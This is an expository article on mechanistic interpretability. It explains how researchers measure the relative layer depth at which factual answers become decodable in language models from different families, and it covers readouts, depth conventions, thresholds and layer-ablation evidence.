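# The relative depth at which factual answers become decodable in language models of different families

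## What it means for an answer to become decodable at a layer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a competent model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". Researchers in interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) have tried to find where between the first and last layers the answer takes shape. They record the model's internal state after each layer and try to extract the answer from it. An answer is *decodable* at a layer if a named extraction procedure, called a *readout*, recovers it there to a stated standard. Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers usually give the location as a *relative depth*, a fraction of the stack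 that runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

### From prompt to prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical tokenizer splits the example into five: "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is". Rarer names are split into smaller pieces. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the case of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. For the France example, the model then processes five vectors in parallel, one for each token position.

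Every layer updates all five vectors using two components. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "is" can take in information from the vector at "France". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The models discussed here are decoder-only, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The vector at "France" therefore cannot depend on the word "is".

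Neither component overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to what is already there. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, write this as

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$$

where $h_l$ stands for the vectors after layer $l$, $h_0$ for the initial embeddings, and $f_l$ for everything that layer $l$ computes, attention and MLP together. The running sum is the *residual stream*. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the equation to show that the stream at any layer equals the input embeddings plus all that the layers so far have added. One can unroll it in the other direction too. With $L$ for the number of layers,

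$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} f_k(h_{k-1})$$

so the final state is the present state plus whatever the remaining layers will contribute. To ask whether an answer is decodable at layer $l$ is to ask what one can get out of the first term without the second.

At the top of the stack, the model converts the vector at the last position into a prediction:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_L))$$

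The function $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales the vector to a standard size. $W_U$ is the *unembedding*, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 rows in GPT-2). Multiplying this matrix by the rescaled vector gives every token a score, or logit. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the final values are positive and sum to one. If "Paris" scores 2 points higher than "Lyon", it is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as probable. The result, $p$, is the model's distribution over next tokens.

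The vectors have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply this last step early, to $h_l$ instead of $h_L$, a technique called the *logit lens*.

### Present, readable, used

Suppose a researcher reports that "Paris" is decodable at layer 20 of a 32-layer model. This finding could support any of three claims, and papers often switch between them.

In the weakest sense, an answer is decodable at a layer if the layer's activation vector contains information about it. The usual test is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a layer's activations. High accuracy on new examples shows that this kind of classifier can recover the label from the vector, but not that later layers use that information. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe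 can succeed by detecting a feature that merely correlates with the label.

The logit lens tests a different claim, that the model's own output layer could already decode the answer. Unlike a probe, it requires the information to lie along the directions given by the rows of $W_U$. A layer might hold "Paris" in some other arrangement, which later layers then convert. A probe would then succeed where the logit lens fails, so the failure would not be evidence that the answer was missing.

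Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. In *activation patching*, researchers copy an internal vector from one run of the model into another and check how the output changes. If a vector from "The capital of Italy is" changes the model's prediction for "The capital of France is" to "Rome", then the vector carried something that the later layers use. Researchers can also erase the information and check whether the output gets worse. A null result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the same output by another route.

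*Inside the Loop* (2026) separately tests what a probe can decode, what the model's own output layer can decode, and what the model relies on. It studies small looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times, on a synthetic task that requires following a chain of links between nodes. It trains a probe for each link at each depth, counts a link as decodable wherever the probe's score reaches 0.5, and defines the *onset* as the first depth at which this happens. It also stops the loop early and applies the model's output layer. To test reliance, it swaps in internal states from a prompt that began at a different node and lets the remaining loops finish. The task does not involve factual recall, so the depths it reports should not be applied to prompts such as "The capital of France is", but another laboratory could apply its definition of onset without guessing.

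Different measurements can give very different results for real facts. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tested 18 open models from eight families on 270 mythological figures from ten cultures. A probe on the residual stream identified a figure's culture with an average accuracy of 0.79 at the best layer, but the models produced the right name in only 26% of cases. With the logit lens, the right name's first token did not reach the threshold of being the top candidate in 5% of cases until between 88% and 97% of the way through the layers. They conclude that the failure is in the readout, not the representation.

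The comparison does not support that conclusion, because the probe and the generation test involved different tasks. The probe had to recover the culture from sentences that already contained the name, such as "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god", so its accuracy of 0.79 does not measure whether the name itself is decodable. In the generation test, the model was given the culture and had to produce the name. Recognising that Zeus is Greek is different from recalling who the Greek sky god is, and a simple classifier reaches 0.60 from the spelling of the names alone. Chelombitko and colleagues also ran a fairer control, in which the model picked the name for a given culture from ten candidates. Accuracy averaged 0.67, so a good part of the gap is real, and the models can often select a name that they fail to produce.

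### Two positions for one fact

A layer holds one vector per token, so a claim that an answer is "decodable at layer 20" must also specify the token position. The two most important positions are the *subject position*, which is the last token of the entity the prompt asks about (here "France"), and the *answer position*, which is the last token of the prompt (here "is"). The model computes its prediction from the vector at the answer position.

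Geva and colleagues traced information about the subject and the relation through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28. In their account, the early MLP layers first add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject position, before any one fact is selected. Information about the relation ("capital of") then reaches the answer position. In later layers, attention at the answer position retrieves the relevant attribute from the subject position.

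"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" applied the output layer to subject vectors in the upper-middle layers and examined the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Close to half were words associated with the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list at layer 22 included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". But the specific answer was rarely at the top. In cases where attention later extracted the answer, it ranked about 1,000th on average when decoded from the subject vector, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and first when decoded from the attention component's output.

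By a loose criterion, the answer is decodable at the subject position many layers before anything can be decoded at the answer position, but it is mostly not the top-ranked token there. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024), a course page on this literature, summarises separate work that found the same pattern, in which factual information sits mainly at the subject position in the first layers and the last position combines it with the rest of the prompt in later layers.

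Word order also affects what can be decoded at the subject position. In "The capital of France is", the word "capital" comes before "France", so attention can carry information about it to that position. In "France has its capital in", it comes after "France", so the vector at "France" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the capital, the currency or the president. If "Paris" can be decoded from that vector, it is decodable as one of many facts about France.

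When a readout picks up "Paris" early at the answer position of a prompt about France's capital, it may have found an association with France and not yet a reply to the question. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention component) that extract the same attributes of a subject whatever the prompt asks. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still brings "basketball" to the final position. One can test for this by running the same readout on a prompt about France's currency and checking whether "Paris" appears there too.

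### Measuring a distribution on its way to the output

Checking whether the correct token ranks first gives a yes-or-no result and ignores most of the probability distribution over tokens. Two quantities from information theory capture more of it.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. Take a vocabulary of only two tokens, "Paris" and "Lyon". If a readout at some middle layer gives each a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two options allow. If the model's final output gives "Paris" 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, the entropy is

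$$-(0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47 \text{ bits.}$$

A distribution with all its probability on one token has an entropy of zero. Entropy does not depend on which token is most probable. A layer that gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, the same as if the two probabilities were swapped.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. For each token, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weights it by the probability in the reference distribution, and adds up the results. With the final output as the reference, the undecided middle layer comes out at

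$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits,}$$

and the layer that favours "Lyon" at about 2.54 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. It is also not symmetric: with the undecided layer as the reference, the first figure becomes 0.74, so a paper has to state which way round it computed the number.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Vedang Lad and colleagues use KL divergence to measure how far a layer's prediction is from the model's final output. This is a sensible measure, but it compares the prediction with the model's own output, not with the truth. The divergence therefore shrinks to zero even if the model ends by predicting a wrong answer, such as "Lyon".

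### Families of models, and the question at issue

A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture and training recipe and differ mainly in size. The families that recur in this literature are Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google), Phi (Microsoft) and the older GPT-2. When an answer becomes decodable at different depths in models from two families, it is hard to say why, because the families differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture at once.

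Pythia removes much of that difficulty. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order, for about 300 billion tokens each. They prioritized consistent design over performance, so they kept some choices they expected to hurt the smaller models.

The Pythia suite is also useful for studying depth because its layer counts do not rise steadily with size. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, the 1-billion-parameter model has 16, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models both have 32. A researcher can compare the last two to test whether an answer becomes decodable at a different layer when the model more than doubles in size but the number of layers stays the same. The comparison is imperfect because other settings, such as the learning rate, also change with size,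 and a pattern found across Pythia models could still be specific to how they were built and trained.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They found that early MLPs at the subject position contribute most to recall in GPT and Llama models, as earlier work on GPT models had suggested, but that early attention contributes more in Qwen and DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek model in their main comparison is a distilled version of Qwen, so these may be one exception rather than two. Families that retrieve facts with different components may also retrieve them at different depths.

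Published depths appear to disagree. Curth and colleagues gave models short stories about relatives and asked how two of the people were related. The logit lens started to yield kinship words around two-thirds of the way through the network, somewhat earlier or later depending on the model family. For mythological names, Chelombitko and colleagues found a median onset at 0.96 of the network's depth, also using a logit lens at the end of the prompt. But Curth and colleagues counted probability on any of 14 kinship words, right or wrong, while Chelombitko and colleagues looked for the first token of one particular name. This difference in criteria may explain more of the gap, which is nearly a third of the network, than differences between the models do.

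A common relative depth would be the strongest regularity, because finding it in one model would show roughly which layer to examine in another. A common order of events is a weaker claim. Lad and colleagues propose four stages, from the assembly of words to a final adjustment of the output, and this order could hold in every family even if the boundaries between stages fell at different depths. It is also possible that neither regularity holds, and that the resemblances between families come from researchers using the same readouts.

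## How models with different layer counts are put on one depth scale

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42, so layer 26 is near the end of the first model and well short of the end of the second. To compare the two, researchers divide by the number of layers:

$$d = \frac{l}{L}$$

A state's relative depth is $l/L$, where $l$ is the number of layers it has passed through and $L$ is the model's total. Layer 26 has a relative depth of 0.81 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) uses this definition to compare the depths at which answers to factual questions settle in four open models.

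### Counting the layers

Layer numbering varies. Software usually numbers layers from 0, so the eighth layer has index 7. Some authors then divide this index by $L-1$, which puts the first layer at 0 and the last at 1. Others count the embedding as a layer. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama 3 8B with 33 layers, almost certainly because it includes the embedding, while Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 32.

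Papers also number layers differently. Curth and colleagues and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) both write $h_8$ for the state after eight layers. Curth and colleagues call this the output of layer 8, while Csordás, Manning and Potts number layers from 0, so they call it the output of layer 7.

The choice of convention matters most in shallow models. The eighth of 12 layers and the 32nd of 48 are both two-thirds of the way through, but they do not always get the same number:

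| Convention | Eighth of 12 layers | 32nd of 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layers passed, divided by $L$ | 8/12 = 0.67 | 32/48 = 0.67 |
| Index from 0, divided by $L$ | 7/12 = 0.58 | 31/48 = 0.65 |
| Index from 0, divided by $L-1$ | 7/11 = 0.64 | 31/47 = 0.66 |
| Embedding counted as the first of $L+1$ layers | 9/13 = 0.69 | 33/49 = 0.67 |

Using one convention throughout does not fully solve the problem, because the error shrinks as models get deeper. With the convention in the second row, the answer would seem to appear 6 points of depth later in the larger model, even though its true relative depth is the same in both.

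The resolution of the depth scale also depends on the layer count. One layer is 8.3 percentage points of depth in a 12-layer model and 2.1 in a 48-layer model. An onset can only fall on a whole layer, so it is rounded up. If the answer becomes readable 60% of the way through both models, that is 7.2 layers into the 12-layer model, so the onset is recorded at layer 8, or 67%. In the 48-layer model, it is recorded at layer 29, or 60%.

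Measuring only some of the layers makes this worse. Chelombitko and colleagues ran activation patching at every fourth layer, a step of 25 percentage points of depth in the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B and about 6 in the 64-layer Qwen3.6 27B. They expect that patching every layer might move their peaks by a layer or two, which could be 12 points in the smaller model. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared models at only five depths, from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points, which can hide a difference of almost a quarter of the network.

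### Reducing a curve to one number

A readout gives a score at every layer, and papers usually summarize the resulting curve as a single depth. The *onset depth* is the first relative depth at which the readout meets a stated threshold, and the *peak depth* is the relative depth at which it is most accurate. The two can be far apart, and the onset depth depends on the threshold.

In a hypothetical example, a probe picks the right capital from 50 candidates in a 12-layer model. Guessing would be right 2% of the time.

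| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 24 | 42 | 56 | 71 | 78 | 74 |

Relative depths taken from the same curve can differ by half the network's depth, depending on which point is measured. With a 5% threshold, the onset is at layer 5, a relative depth of 0.42. With a 50% threshold, it is at layer 9, or 0.75. The peak is at layer 11, or 0.92.

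If answers stay readable once they become readable, a 5% threshold marks the layer by which the easiest 5% of questions have readable answers. A 50% threshold marks the layer by which half of the questions do, which is closer to the depth for a typical question.

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for chance. With ten candidate answers, guessing gives 10%, so every layer would pass a 5% threshold. Rana defines the onset as the first layer where accuracy is at least halfway from chance to its peak. In the invented example, the halfway point is 40%, which the probe reaches at layer 8 (relative depth 0.67). The drawback is that the threshold differs between models, so even a readout that never exceeds 20% has an onset, at around half that accuracy.

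Rana's measurements show how much the choice of threshold can matter. For each answer, he averages the states of all the training questions to which the model gave that answer. He then counts how often a new question's state is closest to the average for the model's own answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this share jumps from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, and he reports layer 15 as the onset. But across his models, the share was already between 20% and 55% before the jump, so a 5% threshold would have put the onset much nearer the input.

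The peak layer can also be a poor marker of depth, because many curves flatten out near their maximum, where a small fluctuation determines which layer is highest. In Rana's results for Llama 3.1 8B, the share peaks at 94%, and it is also 94% at nine-tenths of the model's depth. For the logit lens, the peak can be uninformative. The lens at the last layer is the model's output, so its accuracy there is 100% by construction on questions that the model answers correctly.

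Chelombitko and colleagues mix the two summaries, comparing the peak of their probe with the onset of their logit lens. A peak cannot come before the onset of the same curve, so this choice biases the comparison against their claim that models encode a figure's culture before they can produce the name. They still find that order, or a tie, in all 18 models. Their finding that the probe peaks early in Gemma and late in Qwen2.5 7B is less secure, because the peak of a flat curve can fall almost anywhere.

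A third summary is the depth at which the top answer changes for the last time. Suppose the logit lens ranks "Paris" first at layer 8 of 12, "Lyon" at layer 9, and "Paris" again from layer 10 onwards. The onset for this prompt is layer 8, and the last change is at layer 10. This measure does not require the correct answer, so it also works when the model's final answer is wrong. It has to be computed separately for each prompt, because an average accuracy curve does not show when the top answer changed on individual prompts. A single late switch between two nearly tied answers can also make the measured depth much later.

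Csordás and colleagues use an average instead. Their "depth score" is

$$\frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ measures how strongly layer $l$ affects later computation. A single noisy layer has little influence on this score. On the other hand, if all the important work happened at layers 4 and 12 in equal measure, the score would be 8, a layer at which nothing happened.

### Three rival scales

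Dividing by the layer count $L$ assumes that the layer at which something happens increases in proportion to $L$. There are at least two alternatives. If a process such as combining word pieces into names takes a fixed number of layers, it should end at the same distance from the input in every model. If the last few layers always do the same final processing, it should start at the same distance from the output.

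Suppose an answer becomes readable at layer 16 of a 24-layer model. One can describe that as two-thirds of depth, 16 layers from the input, or eight layers before the end. All three are correct for this model, but they make different predictions for others:

| Layers in the model | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of depth | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Eight layers before the end | 4 | 16 | 28 | 40 |
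| Sixteen layers from the input | none | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The four GPT-2 models have these layer counts, so comparing them can distinguish the three scales. In a 48-layer model, the first two predictions differ by eight layers, but a study restricted to models of about 24 layers could not tell them apart.

Plotting only relative depth can create a false trend. If the answer always appeared eight layers before the end, its relative depth would be 0.33 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.83 in the largest. Answers would seem to appear later in larger models, even though their distance from the output was the same.

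A range of relative depths can also leave it unclear whether answers become decodable a fixed number of layers before the end or at a fixed fraction of depth. Chelombitko and colleagues found logit-lens onsets of 0.88 to 0.97. That range covers layers 14 and 15 of a 16-layer model, one or two layers from the end, and layers 56 to 62 of a 64-layer model, two to eight layers from the end. An onset two layers before the end would fit the range in both models, and so would an onset at a constant fraction of about 0.9.

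All three scales are special cases of a straight line,

$$l^{*} = a + bL$$

where $l^{*}$ is the layer at which the answer appears. A constant distance from the input means $b = 0$. A constant distance from the output means $b = 1$. A constant fraction means $a = 0$, with $b$ as the fraction. One can therefore plot onset layers against layer counts and see which case fits.

Rana's results allow a first attempt:

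| Model | Layers | Onset layer | Relative depth | Layers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 10 | 0.62 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 20 | 0.71 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 26 | 0.62 | 16 |

The best-fitting line through these four points has a slope of 0.57 and an intercept of about one layer, which is close to a constant fraction of depth. But with only four points, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.3 to 1.4, which includes both 0 (a constant layer number) and 1 (a constant distance from the output). The two Llama models alone give a slope of 0.31. A constant distance from the output fails for that pair, because the onset in Llama 3.1 8B comes 17 layers before the end, and Llama 3.2 1B has fewer layers than that in total. A constant fraction also fits poorly, since scaling the smaller model's onset by layer count predicts layer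 20 in the larger model, five layers too late.

Csordás and colleagues found that layers in two Qwen2.5 models correspond best when they are at matching relative depths. This supports scaling depth in proportion to layer count for the network as a whole, but it does not establish that the answer to a factual question appears at a constant fraction of the network's depth.

### Layer counts and widths in the main families

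Testing the scales requires models with substantially different layer counts. Developers' reports, such as *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and Google's *Gemma* (2024), give many of these counts. Among interpretability papers, *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) lists them for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them for the first LLaMA models.

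| Series | Layers at each size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M: 12; 355M: 24; 774M: 36; 1.5B: 48 | *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* |
| Pythia | 70M: 6; 160M: 12; 410M: 24; 1.0B: 16; 1.4B: 24; 2.8B: 32; 6.9B: 32; 12B: 36 | Biderman and colleagues |
| LLaMA (first generation) | 7B: 32; 13B: 40; 33B: 60; 65B: 80 | *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* |
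| Llama 3 | 8B: 32; 70B: 80; 405B: 126 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 16; 3B: 28 | *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 24; 1.5B: 28; 3B: 36; 7B: 28; 14B: 48; 32B: 64; 72B: 80 | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* |
| Gemma | 2B: 18; 7B: 28 | *Gemma* |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 26; 9B: 42; 27B: 46 | *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* |
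| Gemma 4 | E2B: 35; E4B: 42; 26B-A4B: 30; 31B: 60 | Chelombitko and colleagues |

Pythia is often used to study model size, but the models usually chosen from it are a weak test of depth. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* uses the 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B models, which have either 24 or 32 layers. Between models of equal depth, the added parameters come mostly from *width*, the length of the vectors in the residual stream. Width increases from 1,024 to 2,048 in the 24-layer pair and from 2,560 to 4,096 in the 32-layer pair. In a 32-layer model, an onset at two-thirds of depth would fall around layer 21, and an onset eight layers before the end would fall at layer 24. This three-layer difference is small, given that onsets also vary with the threshold.

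Adding the 1.0B model would make the test stronger. It has the same width as the 1.4B model but 16 layers instead of 24, while the 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers but differ in width. Together, the three models could show whether an onset moves with depth or with width. The 1.0B model also has half as many attention heads as the 1.4B model and a higher learning rate, so comparing the two does not perfectly isolate depth. Adding the 70M, 160M and 12B models would extend the range to 6 to 36 layers, although the smallest may answer too few factual questions correctly to be useful.

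In most families, the effects of depth and width cannot be separated, because developers usually make larger models both deeper and wider. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists an extreme case, a series of Qwen3.5 baselines that grows from 8 layers and a width of 512 to 32 layers and a width of 2,048. The width is exactly 64 times the number of layers at every size, so researchers could not attribute a change in onset across the series to depth rather than width. The problem is milder in GPT-2, which can show which depth scale fits, but its deeper models are also wider and have more parameters.

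Qwen2.5 is more useful because its layer counts do not rise steadily with model size. The 3B model has 36 layers, while the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) gives the 1.5B model's width as 1,536, and *Reviser* (2026) gives the 7B model's as 3,584. Comparing these two models therefore tests width alone. Chelombitko and colleagues chose this pair, so their Qwen2.5 results cannot distinguish between the three scales.

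Gemma allows a rough comparison of models with similar parameter counts but different depths. The first Gemma 2B has 18 layers and 1.98 billion parameters outside the embeddings, while Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 2.02 billion. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) lists deeper networks among several changes to the architecture, so a shift in onset between the two models could have causes other than depth.

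### What a fair comparison needs

Models should get the same questions, because the kind of answer affects the shape of the curve. Rana's measure jumps by 41 to 52 percentage points at the onset for countries, cities and languages, but by only 7 to 19 for sports. If one model's test contained more sports questions than another's, that alone could make their onsets differ.

The comparison must also use only questions that every model answers correctly. Otherwise, the same threshold means something different for each model. In the tests by Chelombitko and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B produced the right mythological name in 9% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in 43%. A threshold of 5% is therefore more than half of the first model's accuracy but about a ninth of the second's. The imbalance is large, although this comparison is approximate because the lens detects only the first token of a name.

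Keeping only the questions that every model answers correctly can discard most of them. Rana's four models each answered between 48% and 67% of his questions correctly. If their errors were independent, all four would be right on only about 12%. The real overlap is probably larger because models tend to know the same famous facts, but the shared set then overrepresents those facts. Rana avoids the loss by tracking whatever answer the model gives, right or wrong. His onsets therefore describe the depth at which a model settles on an answer, which may differ from the depth at which it retrieves a correct one.

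Models also differ in their tokenizers. GPT-J has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000, according to *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025). Qwen2.5 has about 152,000, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 262,000 for Gemma 4. A larger vocabulary can keep a name whole that a smaller one splits. If a tokenizer splits "San Salvador", a lens that looks for the first piece may find "San", which also begins "San José" and "San Marino". The answer would then seem to appear before the model had settled on a city. It is safest to keep only answers that are a single token under every tokenizer in the comparison. Each answer should be checked with its leading space, since many tokenizers treat "Paris" with and without the space as different tokens.

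The prompt format also affects the measured depth. Chat models wrap a question in a template, so the answer position usually falls on a formatting token and not on the last word of the question. Chelombitko and colleagues found that with the chat template, the lens decoded "Here" at every layer of Qwen3.6 27B, apparently the start of a stock opening phrase. The patching test scored close to zero for the same reason. With a bare prompt, the lens decoded the names again. They reasonably report the bare-prompt result for this model, but its depth therefore comes from a different prompt format than the other models' depths.

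Each onset also needs an uncertainty interval. Questions about the same person are nearly copies of each other, so treating them as independent makes an estimate look too precise. Rana therefore resamples subjects instead of questions, drawing the test subjects with replacement 300 times, recomputing the result each time and reporting the middle 95%. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* compared prompts about attitudes with control prompts and found the largest difference at 75% of depth for Qwen and 50% for Phi. Every 95% interval included zero, but without the intervals a reader could mistake these depths for a difference between families.

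An interval computed over questions describes only one model, so a claim about models in general needs an interval computed over models. Models from one family do not count as independent observations, since they share an architecture and much of their training data. Chelombitko and colleagues found that probes beat the models' own output in all 18 models, and they report a sign test with a p-value of about 4 in a million. That test treats the 18 models as independent. Counting each of their eight families once raises the p-value to 1 in 256, and counting by developer raises it to 1 in 128, because two of the families are generations of Qwen. The result is still significant, but claims about depth usually rest on much smaller differences. For those claims, one would average the onsets within each family first and then compute the interval across families.

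## Removing and swapping layers: the evidence for four stages

If language models of different families do the same kind of work at the same relative depth, disabling a layer at a given depth should do similar damage in each. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* reports such an experiment on eight models. Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark posted the first version in June 2024 and presented the paper at a workshop that year. They revised it in June 2025, with Lee as a fourth author, and published it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

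They inferred four stages from the pattern of damage and from several measurements on undamaged models. On their account, a transformer first combines word pieces into words and names, then builds up content, then turns that content into candidate next tokens, and finally adjusts the output. An answer would become readable through the logit lens during the third stage, so the depth where that stage begins matters most for comparing families.

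### Deleting a layer and swapping two neighbours

The first intervention, *zero ablation*, replaces a layer's output with zeros. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the state passes on unchanged, as if the layer did not exist. The second intervention runs two neighbouring layers in the opposite order. Let $h$ be the state that reaches layer $l$. After layers $l$ and $l+1$, the three versions of the model hold these states:

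$$\text{intact:}\quad h + f_l(h) + f_{l+1}(h + f_l(h))$$

$$\text{layer } l \text{ deleted:}\quad h + f_{l+1}(h)$$

$$\text{swapped:}\quad h + f_{l+1}(h) + f_l(h + f_{l+1}(h))$$

Deleting layer $l$ removes everything it would have written, so the resulting damage measures how much that layer's contribution matters. When two layers are swapped, both still contribute, but each receives an input it did not get in training. If neither layer uses what the other writes, the result is the same as in the intact model. Swap damage therefore measures how much the order of the two layers matters.

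To keep the two interventions comparable, Lad and colleagues deleted one layer from each swapped pair. If the swap runs the layers in the order 1-2-4-3-5, the matching deletion runs 1-2-4-5. They chose zero ablation because it fits this scheme better than *mean ablation*, which replaces a layer's output with its average over many inputs. But zero ablation can exaggerate a layer's importance. If a layer adds nearly the same vector at every token, that vector carries no information about the text, but later layers were trained with it present, so zeroing it would disrupt them. Mean ablation would leave it in place.

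For each layer tested, Lad and colleagues ran every model on one million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection that Pythia was trained on. They recorded the change in entropy, the KL divergence between the disturbed and intact models' outputs, and the share of tokens on which the two models' top predictions matched. They call this share relative accuracy, but like the divergence, it measures agreement with the intact model rather than correctness.

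The eight models were the four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and four sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 6.9 billion. The two families differ in ways that could affect the result. In each layer, GPT-2 runs attention and then the MLP, while Pythia runs both at once. Unlike Pythia, GPT-2 was trained with *dropout*, which sets random activations to zero so that the network cannot depend heavily on any one.

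### Damage at the ends, tolerance in the middle

With layers deleted or swapped, the models kept between 72% and 95% of their original top predictions without any retraining. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The output then spread over many tokens, with very high entropy, rather than collapsing onto one repeated token.

Swapping the last two layers also ruined Pythia's predictions but left the GPT-2 models' predictions largely intact. Lad and colleagues later write that removing or moving the final layer breaks "the model", which is too general given their own GPT-2 results.

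Between the ends, the models tolerated both interventions, and swaps did less harm than deletions. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the operations commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order, though they add that this needs more experiments. A small calculation suggests a more modest reading. Write $J_l$ for the matrix that describes how layer $l$'s output responds to a small change in its input. To a first approximation, the two interventions change the state by

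$$\text{deletion:}\quad -f_l - J_{l+1} f_l \qquad\qquad \text{swap:}\quad J_l f_{l+1} - J_{l+1} f_l$$

where both $f_l$ and $f_{l+1}$ are computed from $h$. The deletion loses the layer's own contribution, $f_l$. The swap changes only how the two layers respond to each other. Swaps will therefore tend to do less harm whenever neighbouring layers respond weakly to each other, even if both do essential work.

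Models with more layers were more robust, partly because deleting one layer removes a twelfth of the layers in the smallest GPT-2 but only a forty-eighth in the largest. Layer size also differs between families. Total parameters divided by layer count comes to about 31 million for GPT-2 XL and 58 million for Pythia 1.4B. Lad and colleagues suggest that smaller layers and dropout may both explain why GPT-2 was less affected by the damage than Pythia, but acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the causes. A fairer comparison across depths would delete an equal fraction of each network, for example one layer of 12 and four neighbouring layers of 48.

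### The evidence for each stage

The damage by itself divides a model into three regions at most: a fragile first layer, a tolerant middle and, in Pythia, a fragile last layer. It gives no sign of a boundary inside the tolerant middle, where the second stage is supposed to give way to the third. For that boundary, Lad and colleagues rely on other measurements, which in the 2024 version covered different sets of models:

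| Measurement | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbours | GPT-2 (four sizes), Pythia (four sizes) | First layer critical, middle layers tolerant |
| Deleting only attention or only the MLP | GPT-2 XL, Pythia 1.4B | Loss of a late MLP shifts the output more |
| Comparing a layer's output before and after a swap | GPT-2 XL, Pythia 1.4B | Change near the midpoint |
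| Logit-lens KL divergence, size of MLP outputs, counts of neuron types | GPT-2 (four), Pythia (four), Phi (three) | KL falls from about the midpoint, and MLP outputs are largest near the end |

The 2025 revision added Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, bringing the set to 16 models in five families, but it still included no model above 6.9 billion parameters. The main deletion and swap experiments still covered only GPT-2 and Pythia. In Phi, Llama and Qwen, the case for four stages therefore depends mostly on measurements of intact models.

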